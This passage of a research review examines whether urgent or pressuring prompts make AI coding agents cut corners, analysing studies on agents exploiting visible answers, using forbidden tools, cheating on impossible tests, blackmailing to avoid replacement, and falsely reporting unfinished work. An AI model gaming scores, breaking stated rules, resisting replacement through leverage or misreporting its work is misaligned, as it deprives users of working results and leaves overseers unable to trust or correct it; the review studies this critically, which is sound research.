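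An agent that has the answers can reach a perfect public score without improving the program. Chen and colleagues call a run exploitative if a reviewing model, GPT-5.4, finds at least one round in which the agent used the answers as a shortcut. They counted 403 exploitative runs out of 1,326, with at least one on every task.

| Agents | Runs | Exploitative runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 97.1% |
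| GPT-5.3 Codex | 102 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 102 | about 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 102 | about 15% |
| Five Claude models | 510 | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 and three Llama models | 408 | about 4% |

The approximate figures follow from the rates that the study reports for groups of models. Those rates also indicate that the total number of exploitative runs is 403, not the 462 given in the paper's conclusion. The GPT and Claude rates amount to 388 runs. A total of 403 leaves 15 runs for the other four models, which fits the paper's statement that they rarely exploited, whereas 462 would leave 74.

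GPT-5.4, the reviewing model, probably missed some exploits. Four people labelled a sample of rounds. On the 214 rounds compared with their majority verdict, GPT-5.4 missed 15 exploits and wrongly reported two.

Among OpenAI's newer models, the exploitation rate rose from about 15% for GPT-5.2 to 97% for GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues see a general pattern of more capable agents exploiting more. The rank correlation between an agent's private scores and its exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty, where 1 would mean the agents ranked in the same order on both. But the sample is small, with 13 models from four families, and the weakest models may have low rates because they didn't notice the answers or couldn't use them.

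These agents were gaming a score, but they weren't breaking a stated rule under the default instructions, which mentioned that the public file contained the answers and didn't prohibit using them. The instructions also mentioned the hidden evaluation, so an agent had reason to think the user wanted a program that works on new data. Some runs didn't produce one. On a task of locating handwritten Japanese characters in images, Claude Opus 4.6 finished one run with a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00.

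### Harsher messages and a direct prohibition

To see whether the intensity of the demands mattered, Chen and colleagues varied the tone on three of the tasks. They used the two GPT models with the highest exploitation rates, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent attempted each task once per tone, so each tone had only 12 runs.

| Pressure | Example | Exploited by round 5 | Mean round of first exploit | Private performance (rank, 0 to 1) |
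|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High (default) | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Very high | Swearing and insults | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

Agents exploited much earlier under high pressure than under low pressure. The difference of 9 runs against 3 is moderate evidence (p ≈ 0.04, Fisher's exact test). The apparent recovery under very high pressure could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2 for 9 against 5). Every condition also included demands, since even the friendly messages asked for another improvement each round.

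The last column comes closest to measuring the quality of the work. According to the study's text, private performance was best at medium pressure, but in its table the best value is at low pressure, by a wide margin. If the table is right, harsher demands went with programs that did worse on new data, though ranks don't show how much worse. An agent that reaches a perfect public score in round 4 stops there, so it has 26 fewer rounds to improve its program. The poorer programs may therefore result from the exploit rather than from a separate effect of pressure.

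An explicit prohibition made a much larger difference than the tone. With the same tasks and agents, and the pressure kept high, all 12 runs were exploitative under the default instructions. That fell to 9 of 12 when the prompt asked the agent to treat the public answers as part of a held-out test, and to 1 of 12 when it forbade using them for training, tuning or direct prediction.

In one run with the prohibition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed using the answers, then reread the instruction and went back to ordinary improvements. The softer wording left more room for interpretation. Claude Opus 4.6 decided it shouldn't train on the answers but used them to produce its predictions.

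### Time pressure when the permitted tool never works

Agents in *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) could not complete the task without breaking the rules, whereas those in AgentPressureBench could have obeyed the prohibition and kept working.

Their benchmark contains 979 scenarios in which an agent has a routine job in a sensitive field, such as cybersecurity or research on pathogens. The agent can complete the task with either of two simulated tools. The instructions permit one and forbid the other, with an explicit warning about the harm the forbidden tool would do.

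The permitted tool always returns an error, even when the agent calls it correctly. The agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so it cannot fix the error. It can finish the task only by using the forbidden tool.

Each run starts with a stage without pressure, followed by up to 12 increasingly forceful messages. All the messages in a run apply the same kind of pressure, which is one of six kinds, including time pressure. The agent has up to 12 turns at each stage, and if it gives up, it receives the next message. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or completes every stage without using it. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool at any stage.

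| Model | Before any pressure | With time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 20.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% |
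| o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.4% |

The models understood the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time.

It is less clear that time pressure caused the increase, because the "time" messages change several things at once. As the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, the predicted losses grow from under 5% to over 95%, progress checks go from monthly to every second, and the senders go from automated notifications to executives. Under this report's distinctions, the messages combine a verbal deadline with high stakes and pressure from authority.

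The other five kinds of pressure gave similar averages, between 42.8% and 49.0%. One of them, at 48.2%, used messages suggesting that fewer of the agent's actions would be reviewed, which is hardly pressure in the ordinary sense. If such different messages have nearly the same effect, much of it may come from the repeated errors and repeated prompts to continue that the runs share.

Agents under pressure also had more opportunities to break the rule. The first column covers one stage and the second covers up to 13. If an agent had the same probability $p$ of using the forbidden tool at every stage, and the stages were independent, its probability of using it at least once would be

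$$1 - (1 - p)^{13}$$

For GPT-4o, with $p$ = 4.7%, this calculation predicts 47%, slightly more than the 44.4% in the table. For Claude Sonnet 4, it predicts 38%, more than twice the measured rate. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool more often than predicted (80.2% against 39%).

The calculation exaggerates the effect of extra opportunities, because an agent that has resisted once in a scenario is more likely to resist again. The messages probably had some effect. Across all six kinds of pressure, 8.5% of GPT-4o's violations came before any message and 22.3% came after the first one. If the probability of a violation had stayed constant, slightly fewer would have come after the first message than before it. But the first message is the mildest. To separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition, the researchers would need a control with the same number of turns and neutral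 messages.

Even with that control, PropensityBench would measure whether agents break rules when the permitted tool fails, not the quality of rushed work. It has no condition in which the deadline is close and the permitted tool works, which is the usual situation when someone asks a coding agent to hurry. The models tested are also from 2024 and 2025.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety compared possible and impossible tasks. Four models, working as agents, had to write a Python program that sorts a list within a time limit. The limit applied to the program's running time, not to the agent's work. The experiment used four limits, and the agents could meet only two of them without cheating.

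Each prompt contained a threat to replace the agent, a threat to restrict its abilities, or no threat. Half of the prompts also prohibited changes to the tests and time limits. Each model attempted each of the 24 combinations once.

When an honest solution was possible, no agent cheated in any of the 48 runs, 32 of which included a threat. When no honest solution was possible, GPT-5 mini cheated in all 12 of its runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 each, and Llama 4 Maverick in 2. Threats mattered less than whether the task could be solved honestly, though the other three models generally cheated least without a threat. Every model cheated at least once despite the prohibition on cheating.

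This is the best evidence in these studies that a blocked route matters more than the pressure, but the choice of task limits it. Python has a built-in sorting function, so cheating on the easier versions would have saved an agent little effort. A large feature offers many more opportunities to leave something out. Also, with 32 runs, a true cheating rate of up to about 9% could plausibly have produced no cases.

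The results also depended on the prompt's phrasing. The first version encouraged agents to consider all possibilities. The students then removed such hints, toned down the dramatic language and added a stricter prohibition to some prompts. After these changes, Claude Opus 4 cheated in 1 of 36 runs, down from 10 of 24, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still cheated 10 times and Llama 4 Maverick's count rose from 2 to 5.

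### A travel deadline that conflicts with a rule

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) tested agents on travel planning, web navigation, general tool use and a medical scenario. In the high-pressure versions, the user's goal conflicted with a strict rule. Some of these tasks could not be completed within the rules, and the right response was to refuse and explain why.

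| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety to succeed. GPT-4o's results fit this, but three of the five models succeeded less often under high pressure, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest fall in rule-following. Some of its agents may simply have found the conflicting tasks harder.

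Another of their tests supports this doubt. They shielded the agent's planning component from urgent wording and failed attempts. If these pressure signals alone caused the drop in rule-following, the shield should have eliminated it. GPT-4o's rule-following still fell by 14.6 points, compared with 16.6 without the shield. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 12.5 points instead of 22.4, so the signals may account for a little under half of its drop.

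One example isolates the effect of urgent wording. An agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. under a rule against air travel, and finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. When the request emphasises urgency, the agent books a flight as an exception. Without the urgency cues, it finds the same conflict and refuses. Deadline research needs this kind of comparison, but Jiang and Tang present it as a case study and don't report how often each outcome occurred.

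### From a forbidden tool to "the demo is tomorrow"

Someone who uses these studies as evidence about deadline prompts has to make an argument along these lines:

1. Agents under pressure game scores and break rules.
2. A deadline in a prompt puts an agent under the same kind of pressure.
3. An agent with a deadline has a similar incentive to take a shortcut.
4. Agents behave in real projects as they do in these tests.
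5. An agent that takes serious shortcuts will also take small ones, such as skipping a test.

If all five claims hold, deadline prompts should make agents cut corners. The evidence for the first claim is good, at least for many models in these setups, but the evidence for the other four is weaker.

Deadlines differ from the pressure in most of these studies. In AgentPressureBench, the user gives the agent a number to raise and rejects the result up to 30 times, but never mentions a deadline. A message like "The demo is tomorrow" gives the agent no number to raise. PropensityBench includes a deadline but raises the stakes along with it, and its messages about time had about the same effect as those about money or oversight.

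The argument fails most clearly on the incentive to cheat. A shortcut is attractive to an agent whose only permitted tool is broken, or whose program would have to run impossibly fast, but most coding tasks with a deadline can be finished honestly, often in minutes. In the sorting experiment, cheating disappeared once an honest solution existed. AgentPressureBench is a partial exception, because its agents could always keep improving their programs and many still exploited the answers. But honest work would rarely have produced the perfect score that ended the demands. When a clear rule prohibited the shortcut, 11 of 12 runs did not use it.

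Artificial scenarios could bias the results in either direction. In the first version of the sorting experiment, Claude Opus 4 remarked in 8 of 24 runs that it might be in a test, and cheated in 5 of those 8. When the students later asked it to consider whether it was in a test, it decided that it was in 29 of 36 runs, and cheated in none of those. Jiang and Tang regard their results as a lower bound because the consequences in their tests were only simulated. That may be true for equally severe conflicts in real use. But their tasks contain far more such conflicts than ordinary work does, so the rates can't be a lower bound for everyday requests.

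Evidence that pressure leads agents to take serious shortcuts, such as copying the answers, doesn't show that it leads them to take small ones, such as leaving out a test, because the two may have different causes. An agent that games a score is trying to raise a number it can see, and it may work hard to do so. Leaving out a test that nobody will run doesn't raise any score. In subaud's larger experiment, which had a deadline but no score to raise and no blocked route, the programs written under the deadline weren't missing more features than the others.

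A defender of the argument could reply that real deadlines rarely come without a demand to meet some visible measure. A developer is likely to write "the demo is tomorrow, and all the tests have to pass tonight". If one of those tests depends on an outside service that is down, the agent can't make it pass honestly, much like the agents with the impossible sorting task. Broken tools and missing permissions are common enough in software projects that this will sometimes happen.

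This reply is right about the risk, but it doesn't show that the deadline contributes to it. "All the tests have to pass" might lead to the same shortcut without a deadline, just as the impossible sorting limits did without a threat. An experimenter could check by running eight versions of the task, one for each combination of including or omitting the deadline, the demand for passing tests and the broken service. If the deadline increased cheating only when the service was down, people with ordinary tasks would have little reason to worry about mentioning a deadline.

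Meiklejohn's incident, in which Claude Code broke a project rule while users waited, has the mixture that the reply describes. But Claude Code could still have taken the permitted route of fixing the code and letting it run. This single incident, which has no comparison, is a reason not to assume that agents break rules only when they have no other way to finish.

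## Explanations of the effect and how general each would make it

If a deadline in the prompt does make a coding agent write worse code, how general the effect is depends on its cause. It could occur in almost every language model if it is a habit learned from human text, but would be confined to the experiment if it came from a badly chosen control prompt. The main result to explain is the low score of the deadline parsers on both Claude models in subaud's larger experiment. A good explanation must also fit the results for the URL shorteners, where the deadline made no difference, and the rate limiters, where the deadline versions scored higher.

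| Explanation | Mechanism | Prediction | Where the effect would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to do less | The model infers that the user will accept a rougher result | No gap once the prompt says the full specification still applies | Most models that interpret requests, mainly on vague tasks |
| Rushed work in the training text | Urgent words make output like hurried human work more likely | Faults like those of hurried programmers | Any model trained on human text, in any kind of work |
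| Less effort | The model reasons or checks less | Fewer tokens, tool calls or test runs | Models that adjust their effort to the wording |
| Distraction | Any extra sentence draws the model away from the task | Calm or irrelevant sentences do as much harm | Many models, but not only with deadlines |
| A state resembling desperation | An internal pattern changes the model's choices | Shortcuts, mostly after repeated failures | Models with such a pattern, when a task goes badly |
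| Noise or the control prompt | The deadline does nothing | No gap with more runs and a bare control | Nowhere |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A model might take urgency as permission to do less because people in its training text did, and it might then run fewer tests.

### Permission to do less

A developer who mentions a demo may be willing to accept a rougher program, and a model that guesses at unstated wishes may write one. If so, explicit permission to deliver rougher work should have a stronger effect than urgency alone, and the model should drop what a hurried developer would miss least, such as extras and tests.

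*Under Pressure* compares permission with urgency. The main experiment used a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, and four coding tasks that no program can solve, such as summing a list of any length in constant time. After the first attempt, the model received a follow-up message in one of eight styles, with 20 conversations for each. One message included the sentence "A narrow shortcut is acceptable if it gets the visible checks green." After that message, 11 of 20 final answers contained shortcut language, compared with 3 after the urgent message and none after the calm one.

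The measure is biased toward finding shortcuts under the permission message, because the software searched each answer for a list of phrases that included "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which both appear in that message. A model that merely repeated the request would count as taking a shortcut. A better sign of a shortcut is a program that passes all the visible tests and fails some hidden ones. That happened in 3 of 20 conversations with permission and in none with urgency, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.23). The urgent message also contained some permission, since it asked for something that "works on the visible inputs".

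The calm message causes a similar problem. It told the model that the constraint "cannot be satisfied honestly", which supplied both the right answer and some of the words that the software counted as honest. Seven of 20 answers after the calm message contained such words, for example "impossible" or "cannot", compared with three after the urgent message.

subaud's larger experiment doesn't fit the permission explanation well. The reviewer found no more missing features under the deadline than elsewhere, and most of the parser's reported faults were in features that the agent had tried to build. A customer at a demo would gladly do without a few tests, but would notice a table with its columns in the wrong places. Permission could still explain such faults if the agent took it as permission to check less.

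The quality rules in subaud's first experiment raised the scores under the deadline, as this explanation predicts, but they would probably have helped an agent without a deadline too.

Meiklejohn similarly thinks that Claude Code knew the rules during the live show but wrongly judged that urgency overrode them.

If this explanation is right, the effect should be common among models that interpret requests but shrink as the request becomes more precise. subaud's specifications listed six or seven required features each, which left fairly little to infer. Many real requests only describe a problem, so an agent could more easily conclude that the user wants less.

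### Rushed work in the training text

A language model learns which kinds of text tend to go together. If urgent messages in its training data often come with hasty code, an urgent prompt may make hasty code more likely, even if the model infers nothing about what the user wants. Deaconu and colleagues similarly suggest that coercive language may go with shorter, task-focused answers in the training text, and formal language with better-documented ones. They expect the effect mainly where the model has freedom, such as in comments and the length of the answer, and less where tests enforce a correct result.

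Their own results only partly fit this explanation. Programs written under the threatening prompt contained fewer comments, but they weren't shorter overall and were correct slightly less often.

The explanation also depends on hurried people writing worse code, and there is decent evidence that they do. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers selected from 5,414 sources. Most of the high-quality studies found that time pressure raised productivity and lowered quality. Tight deadlines did more harm on algorithmic tasks, and the effect also depended on people's knowledge. In an accounting study, for example, professionals did better under time pressure, while students did worse.

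Some pressure may help people. Kuutila and colleagues describe the Yerkes-Dodson law from psychology, under which performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. According to another theory, people who are short of time "tunnel", preferring a solution that is quick to build even if it causes trouble later, but they also focus and stop adding unnecessary refinements.

A third approach distinguishes pressure that challenges people from pressure that hinders them. The urgent need to finish important work can be a challenge, while an impossible schedule is a hindrance. The review gives the Apollo 13 ground crew as an example of a team that worked exceptionally well under extreme time pressure. These theories mostly come from outside software, and Kuutila and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out when time pressure helps programmers and when it harms them.

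*Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) lists hypotheses that need more evidence in software engineering. One is that time pressure causes more errors in complex tasks than in simple ones. Another is that soft deadlines, where a feature can wait for the next release, reduce or remove the harm.

subaud's results resemble the human pattern in some ways. Splitting a table into cells correctly, with escaped characters and optional borders, is arguably the most algorithmic of the three tasks, and the parser is where the deadline versions did worst. If subaud is right that the deadline produced leaner rate limiters, that would look like the focus that people gain when time is short.

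But this match is weak evidence, because a theory that allows both harm and benefit would fit almost any outcome. The match is also incomplete, because people speed up under deadlines and the agents didn't consistently do so. Much of the harm to people presumably comes from a real shortage of time, and the agents weren't short of time. A model could only learn the effects of such a shortage as a pattern in text.

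It is unclear how often the training text would show that pattern. Some of the short notes that accompany changes to public code will mention a quick fix before a demo, but most code probably doesn't come with the message that set its deadline. Text about emergencies may also have the opposite effect. Experienced engineers often write the public accounts of how a team repaired an outage, so an outage in the prompt might make expert work more likely. That would fit the small gains that Jadhav and colleagues found with their outage prompt, but nobody has tested this explanation.

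Models' responses to persuasion also match people's only loosely. Deaconu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 49 independent samples in which pressure reliably worsened people's task results, rational persuasion improved them, and offers of exchange had no significant effect. The code results match only for pressure. An offer of credit was associated with better comments, and logical reasons were associated with more answers that got stuck in repetition.

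This explanation would make the effect the most general, since nearly every language model learns from human text. The effect should then appear in reports and legal summaries as well as in code, and even in models with no instruction training.

### Less effort

Agents can spend less effort by reasoning for fewer tokens, reading fewer files or stopping after one run of the tests. If less effort causes the lower quality, urgent runs should show at least one of these changes, and urgent and calm runs with equal effort should produce equally good code.

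Wording can change how much a model reasons. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), agents using six models attempted eight unseen tasks five times each per prompt variant. An instruction labelled "multiple approaches" multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4, depending on the model. One labelled "deep thinking" multiplied it by 1.6 to 2.2 on the models that received it in this round.

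The extra reasoning from "deep thinking" roughly doubled the running time, but the agents didn't run more tests or otherwise change how they used their tools. To find out whether a deadline makes agents check less, an experimenter therefore has to count test runs, because token counts can change for other reasons.

Less reasoning didn't necessarily mean worse work. A variant labelled "bounded efficiency" caused no extra reasoning on any of the six models. It halved the reasoning of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, while its success rate stayed the same, though with 40 runs per model and variant, the comparison could have missed a modest drop in that rate.

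The running times in subaud's experiments give this explanation little support, since the deadline hardly changed them in one experiment and lengthened one run in the other. But running time is a crude measure of effort, and subaud's posts contain no counts of tokens, tool calls or test runs, although these would be easy to collect from the record Claude Code keeps of each session. The study of requested working times is consistent with the efficiency result, since asking for a shorter period didn't measurably lower the score on most tasks.

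An effect of this kind should be largest in models that adjust their own reasoning to each request, and it should shrink when the user sets a fixed, high level of effort. It should also grow with task difficulty, because the extra checks would find nothing on an easy task.

### Distraction by any extra wording

Perhaps any sentence irrelevant to the task makes the work slightly worse, whatever it is about. A mention of tomorrow's demo, for example, has nothing to do with parsing tables. subaud suggests something like this for Opus in *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency*: the model already does close to its best, so anything that distracts it from the work can only hurt.

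The evidence for distraction is that all five of the other framings scored below the control on Opus. But the control was also a framing, about as long as the others and no more a part of the specification, so distraction alone should have lowered its score too. Chance could also explain the result, since the control would come first in one experiment out of six even if all six framings were equally good.

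A small side test on the parser is evidence against distraction as the explanation. subaud shortened the research-spike prompt, which described the work as exploratory and mentioned a design discussion with peers. The average score was 7.38 with only the exploratory part, 7.38 with only the part about peers, and 7.31 with both. Removing half of the irrelevant text therefore barely changed the score, whereas adding the urgent sentence lowered it, though each version had only four programs.

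Larger studies contain similar evidence. The developer and expert roles in Jadhav and colleagues' prompts added nothing to the task, and neither changed the average pass rate of any of the four standard models by more than about 1.7 percentage points. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, repeating the requirements word for word left the amount of reasoning about the same. The amount of reasoning does not measure output quality, but this result gives no sign that extra text disrupts the model much.

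If deadlines lower output quality only by distracting the model, the effect would be general across models and have nothing to do with time. "Happy Friday!" would do as much damage as "The demo is tomorrow", and developers could solve the problem by including only the task in the prompt. Experiments could compare the deadline with an irrelevant sentence of the same length to measure how much of the effect comes from the extra sentence alone.

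### A state resembling desperation

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity, and extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they call a vector. Anthropic stresses that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

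One experiment used coding tasks with sets of tests that no honest solution could fully pass. In the published example, the model had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a fast shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Activity along the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

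To find out whether the pattern helped cause the cheating, the researchers steered the model by artificially strengthening or weakening a vector while it worked. On a set of similar tasks, strengthening the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it. Anthropic shows the hacking rates in a chart but gives no figures in the text.

In another experiment, the model acted as an office assistant that was about to be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 did so 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they steered in the opposite direction.

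In the coding experiment, the model's reasoning did not always show signs of the problem. When the researchers weakened "calm", the cheating came with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical.

#### From steering to an urgent prompt

Desperation can explain worse code under a deadline only if the deadline activates the desperation vector, the activation is strong enough to affect the code, and it leads to careless work as well as cheating. Steering experiments test none of these conditions. They show what happens when researchers set the vector themselves, possibly at a strength that no ordinary prompt would produce.

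Anthropic shows that a small change to a prompt can change activity along the vectors. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers changed only the size of the dose. As the dose approached a life-threatening level, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. To test deadlines the same way, a researcher could keep the coding task fixed, vary the time until the demo from a week to 20 minutes, and measure activity along the "desperate" vector.

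Two of Anthropic's examples come closer to time pressure. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained. The vector also became active deep into a coding session, when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. According to Cognition, the version of Claude used in that session took shortcuts when it believed its context window was nearly full. The vector's activation may have caused those shortcuts, but Cognition didn't measure it.

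subaud's parser is a less promising case. Claude could finish it within minutes, and subaud doesn't report that the agents failed repeatedly or considered cheating. Anthropic also found that the vectors are mostly local, which means that they reflect what matters for the text the model is reading or about to write. They don't track a lasting mood. One sentence about a demo at the start of the prompt might therefore activate the vector briefly and have little effect by the time the agent writes its tests, unless the agent's reasoning returns to the deadline.

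The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these patterns work as emotions do. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, where an emotion vector influences the output "in the same way that any other contextual feature" does. They think Anthropic may have found representations of what emotion words mean. Anthropic could reply that it claims only that the patterns influence behaviour, which the steering results support.

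For deadlines, the origin of the vectors matters more than whether they should be called emotions. According to Anthropic, the model acquires them while learning to predict human text, and later training adjusts when they activate. Desperation may therefore be the internal form of the habit described above, associating urgent situations with corner-cutting as the training text does. The two explanations compete only if they make incompatible predictions. A calm request for hasty work might be such a case, since it should reproduce the human habit without activating "desperate".

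*Under Pressure* looks for similar patterns in small models, but its measurements are hard to interpret. Of the seven message styles compared with calm, urgency changed the internal activity most (a distance of 41.0) and permission to take a shortcut changed it least (24.1). Yet permission produced the most shortcut language. The measurement came from the last token of each answer, in the model's final layer, which largely determines what the model will write next. It may therefore show only that urgent answers ended differently, for example in the middle of a program, since the software cut off every answer at 220 tokens.

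Steering had opposite effects on two models in that study. Adding the direction associated with the permission message raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in a 2B model but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in a 0.8B model. Each figure comes from only four prompts.

A convincing test on a large model would need to combine urgent prompts with steering. Suppose an urgent prompt activated the "desperate" vector and lowered the quality of the code. If holding the vector at its usual level restored the quality, desperation would be a good explanation. If the quality stayed low, the vector's activation would be a side effect. The test requires access to a model's internal activity, so only Anthropic can run it on Claude, but other researchers could try it on open-weight models.

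### Noise and the request for quality

The last explanation needs no mechanism in the model, because chance or the control prompt's request for quality could account for the gap.

The parser scores support the request for quality as an explanation more strongly than subaud's discussion suggests. Only two of the six framings, the control and the time-abundance prompt ("quality over speed"), asked for quality. They ranked in the top two on both Sonnet and Opus. If the framings were ranked at random for each model, this would happen about once in 225 experiments.

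The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks from the number, because it is one of many that a reader could look for after seeing the results. It also doesn't hold on the other two tasks, where the control came fifth of six both times. A request for quality is still a plausible cause. GPT-4o gained about five points when Jadhav and colleagues asked it to be thorough, and "deep thinking" changed the reasoning length of every model that received it.

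The request for quality can't explain all the differences in score on the parser. The other four framings contained no such request, and among these the deadline scored lowest on both models. If their order were random, that would happen in one of 16 experiments on average. The data fit two effects of similar size, in which asking for quality raises the score and mentioning urgency lowers it. They also fit an explanation in which the request helps, the deadline has no effect, and its low scores are due to chance.

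If the effect is only noise, it would not generalize, and other researchers would find gaps in either direction. If a request for quality explains the effect, it would generalize in a different sense. Developers would lose little by mentioning a deadline, but might gain something by adding a sentence about the standard they expect.

### Urgent wording outside programming

If urgency works through permission or through habits in the training text, it should also affect tasks without code. In the question-answering tests of *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, urgent prompts made answers shorter but hardly less accurate. In the negotiation study, a reminder to act with urgency led to more deals than an exact countdown did. Urgent prompts changed how models behaved in both studies, but neither study shows that their work got worse.

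Jadhav and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Li, Wang and others, *Large language models understand and can be enhanced by emotional stimuli*, as evidence that urgent or emotional wording sometimes improves accuracy on benchmarks. Deaconu and colleagues give "This implementation is crucial for my project" as an example of the technique. That sentence mentions importance but not time, so a benefit from it would be an effect of high stakes and wouldn't show that a deadline helps. A model that works harder on important tasks might still cut corners on hurried ones.

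These results best fit explanations in which the effect of hurrying depends on the task. In a negotiation, a quick decision can be the right one, and in question answering, a short answer can be as correct as a long one. A parser with many awkward cases may be unusual in that omitting nearly any check makes the result worse. Deaconu and colleagues make the related point, based on earlier research, that models seem more sensitive to wording on open-ended or complex tasks than on tasks with one clear solution.

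### Does the effect follow from instruction following?

Developers train language models to do what users ask, and a model that does this well may respond to hints as well as explicit instructions. On this view, some sensitivity to deadlines is unavoidable and should be stronger in models with more of this training.

The best available comparison suggests the opposite. According to Jadhav and colleagues, OpenAI explicitly optimised the GPT-4.1 family for better instruction following. Across their 27 prompts, the scores of the two GPT-4.1 models varied by 6 to 7 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 for the two GPT-4o models. The researchers suggest this training made the newer models more robust.

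Part of the difference comes from the scale. GPT-4.1 solved about 90% of the problems with the plain prompt, so it had little room to improve. Odds, meaning the number of solved problems for each unsolved one, allow for this to some extent. GPT-4o scored 87.8% with its best prompt and 75.0% with its worst, so the best prompt multiplied its odds of success by

$$\frac{0.878/0.122}{0.750/0.250} = \frac{7.2}{3.0} = 2.4$$

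The factor is 1.8 for GPT-4.1, which scored 90.9% and 84.8%. The smaller and larger models in each family have nearly the same factor. The GPT-4.1 models still varied less, but the contrast is no longer two to one.

The range also covers changes in the output format and the assigned role, not just urgency, and GPT-4o's lowest score came from a prompt with no urgent words. Where the urgent prompts changed the average score noticeably, they raised it, so the comparison can't show which models a deadline would harm. The two families probably also differ in their training data and other training methods, any of which could have made GPT-4.1 steadier.

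The hypothesis is ambiguous because "following instructions" can mean following them literally or inferring what the user wants. A literal model would ignore "The demo is tomorrow", since the sentence contains no instruction, while a model that infers intent might take it as a reason to write a rougher program. Training could strengthen either tendency or both. GPT-4.1's steadiness would fit a model that had become more literal, and Claude's lower parser scores would fit one that infers what the user wants.

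A researcher could separate these possibilities by testing several versions of one open-weight model with different amounts of instruction training. Each version would get the same fully specified task, with and without a bare deadline. If the harm grew with the training, instruction following would be a likely cause. If the deadline did as much harm to the least trained version, the habit would more likely come from the human text. That version may be too unreliable to work as an agent, so the test would have to start with single functions, where existing studies have found little harm from urgent words.

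## Detecting and preventing the losses

The easiest way to find skipped work is to ask the agent whether it left anything out, but someone has to check the answer because coding agents often report work they didn't do, even without a deadline. Checks that don't rely on the agent's word are best supported by evidence. Changing the prompt takes less effort, but experimenters have barely tested prompt changes under deadline pressure.

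### Reports of work that never happened

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

The team also analysed 339 claims that agents had admitted or corrected after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user was waiting for hadn't changed. The tests had passed, which made the false report more convincing.

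*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers far more sessions but counts only problems that developers objected to. Inaccurate reports appeared in 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes it counted, and their share grew over time while the overall rate of problems fell. Because the figure is a share of complaints, it doesn't show how often agents misreport, and it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed.

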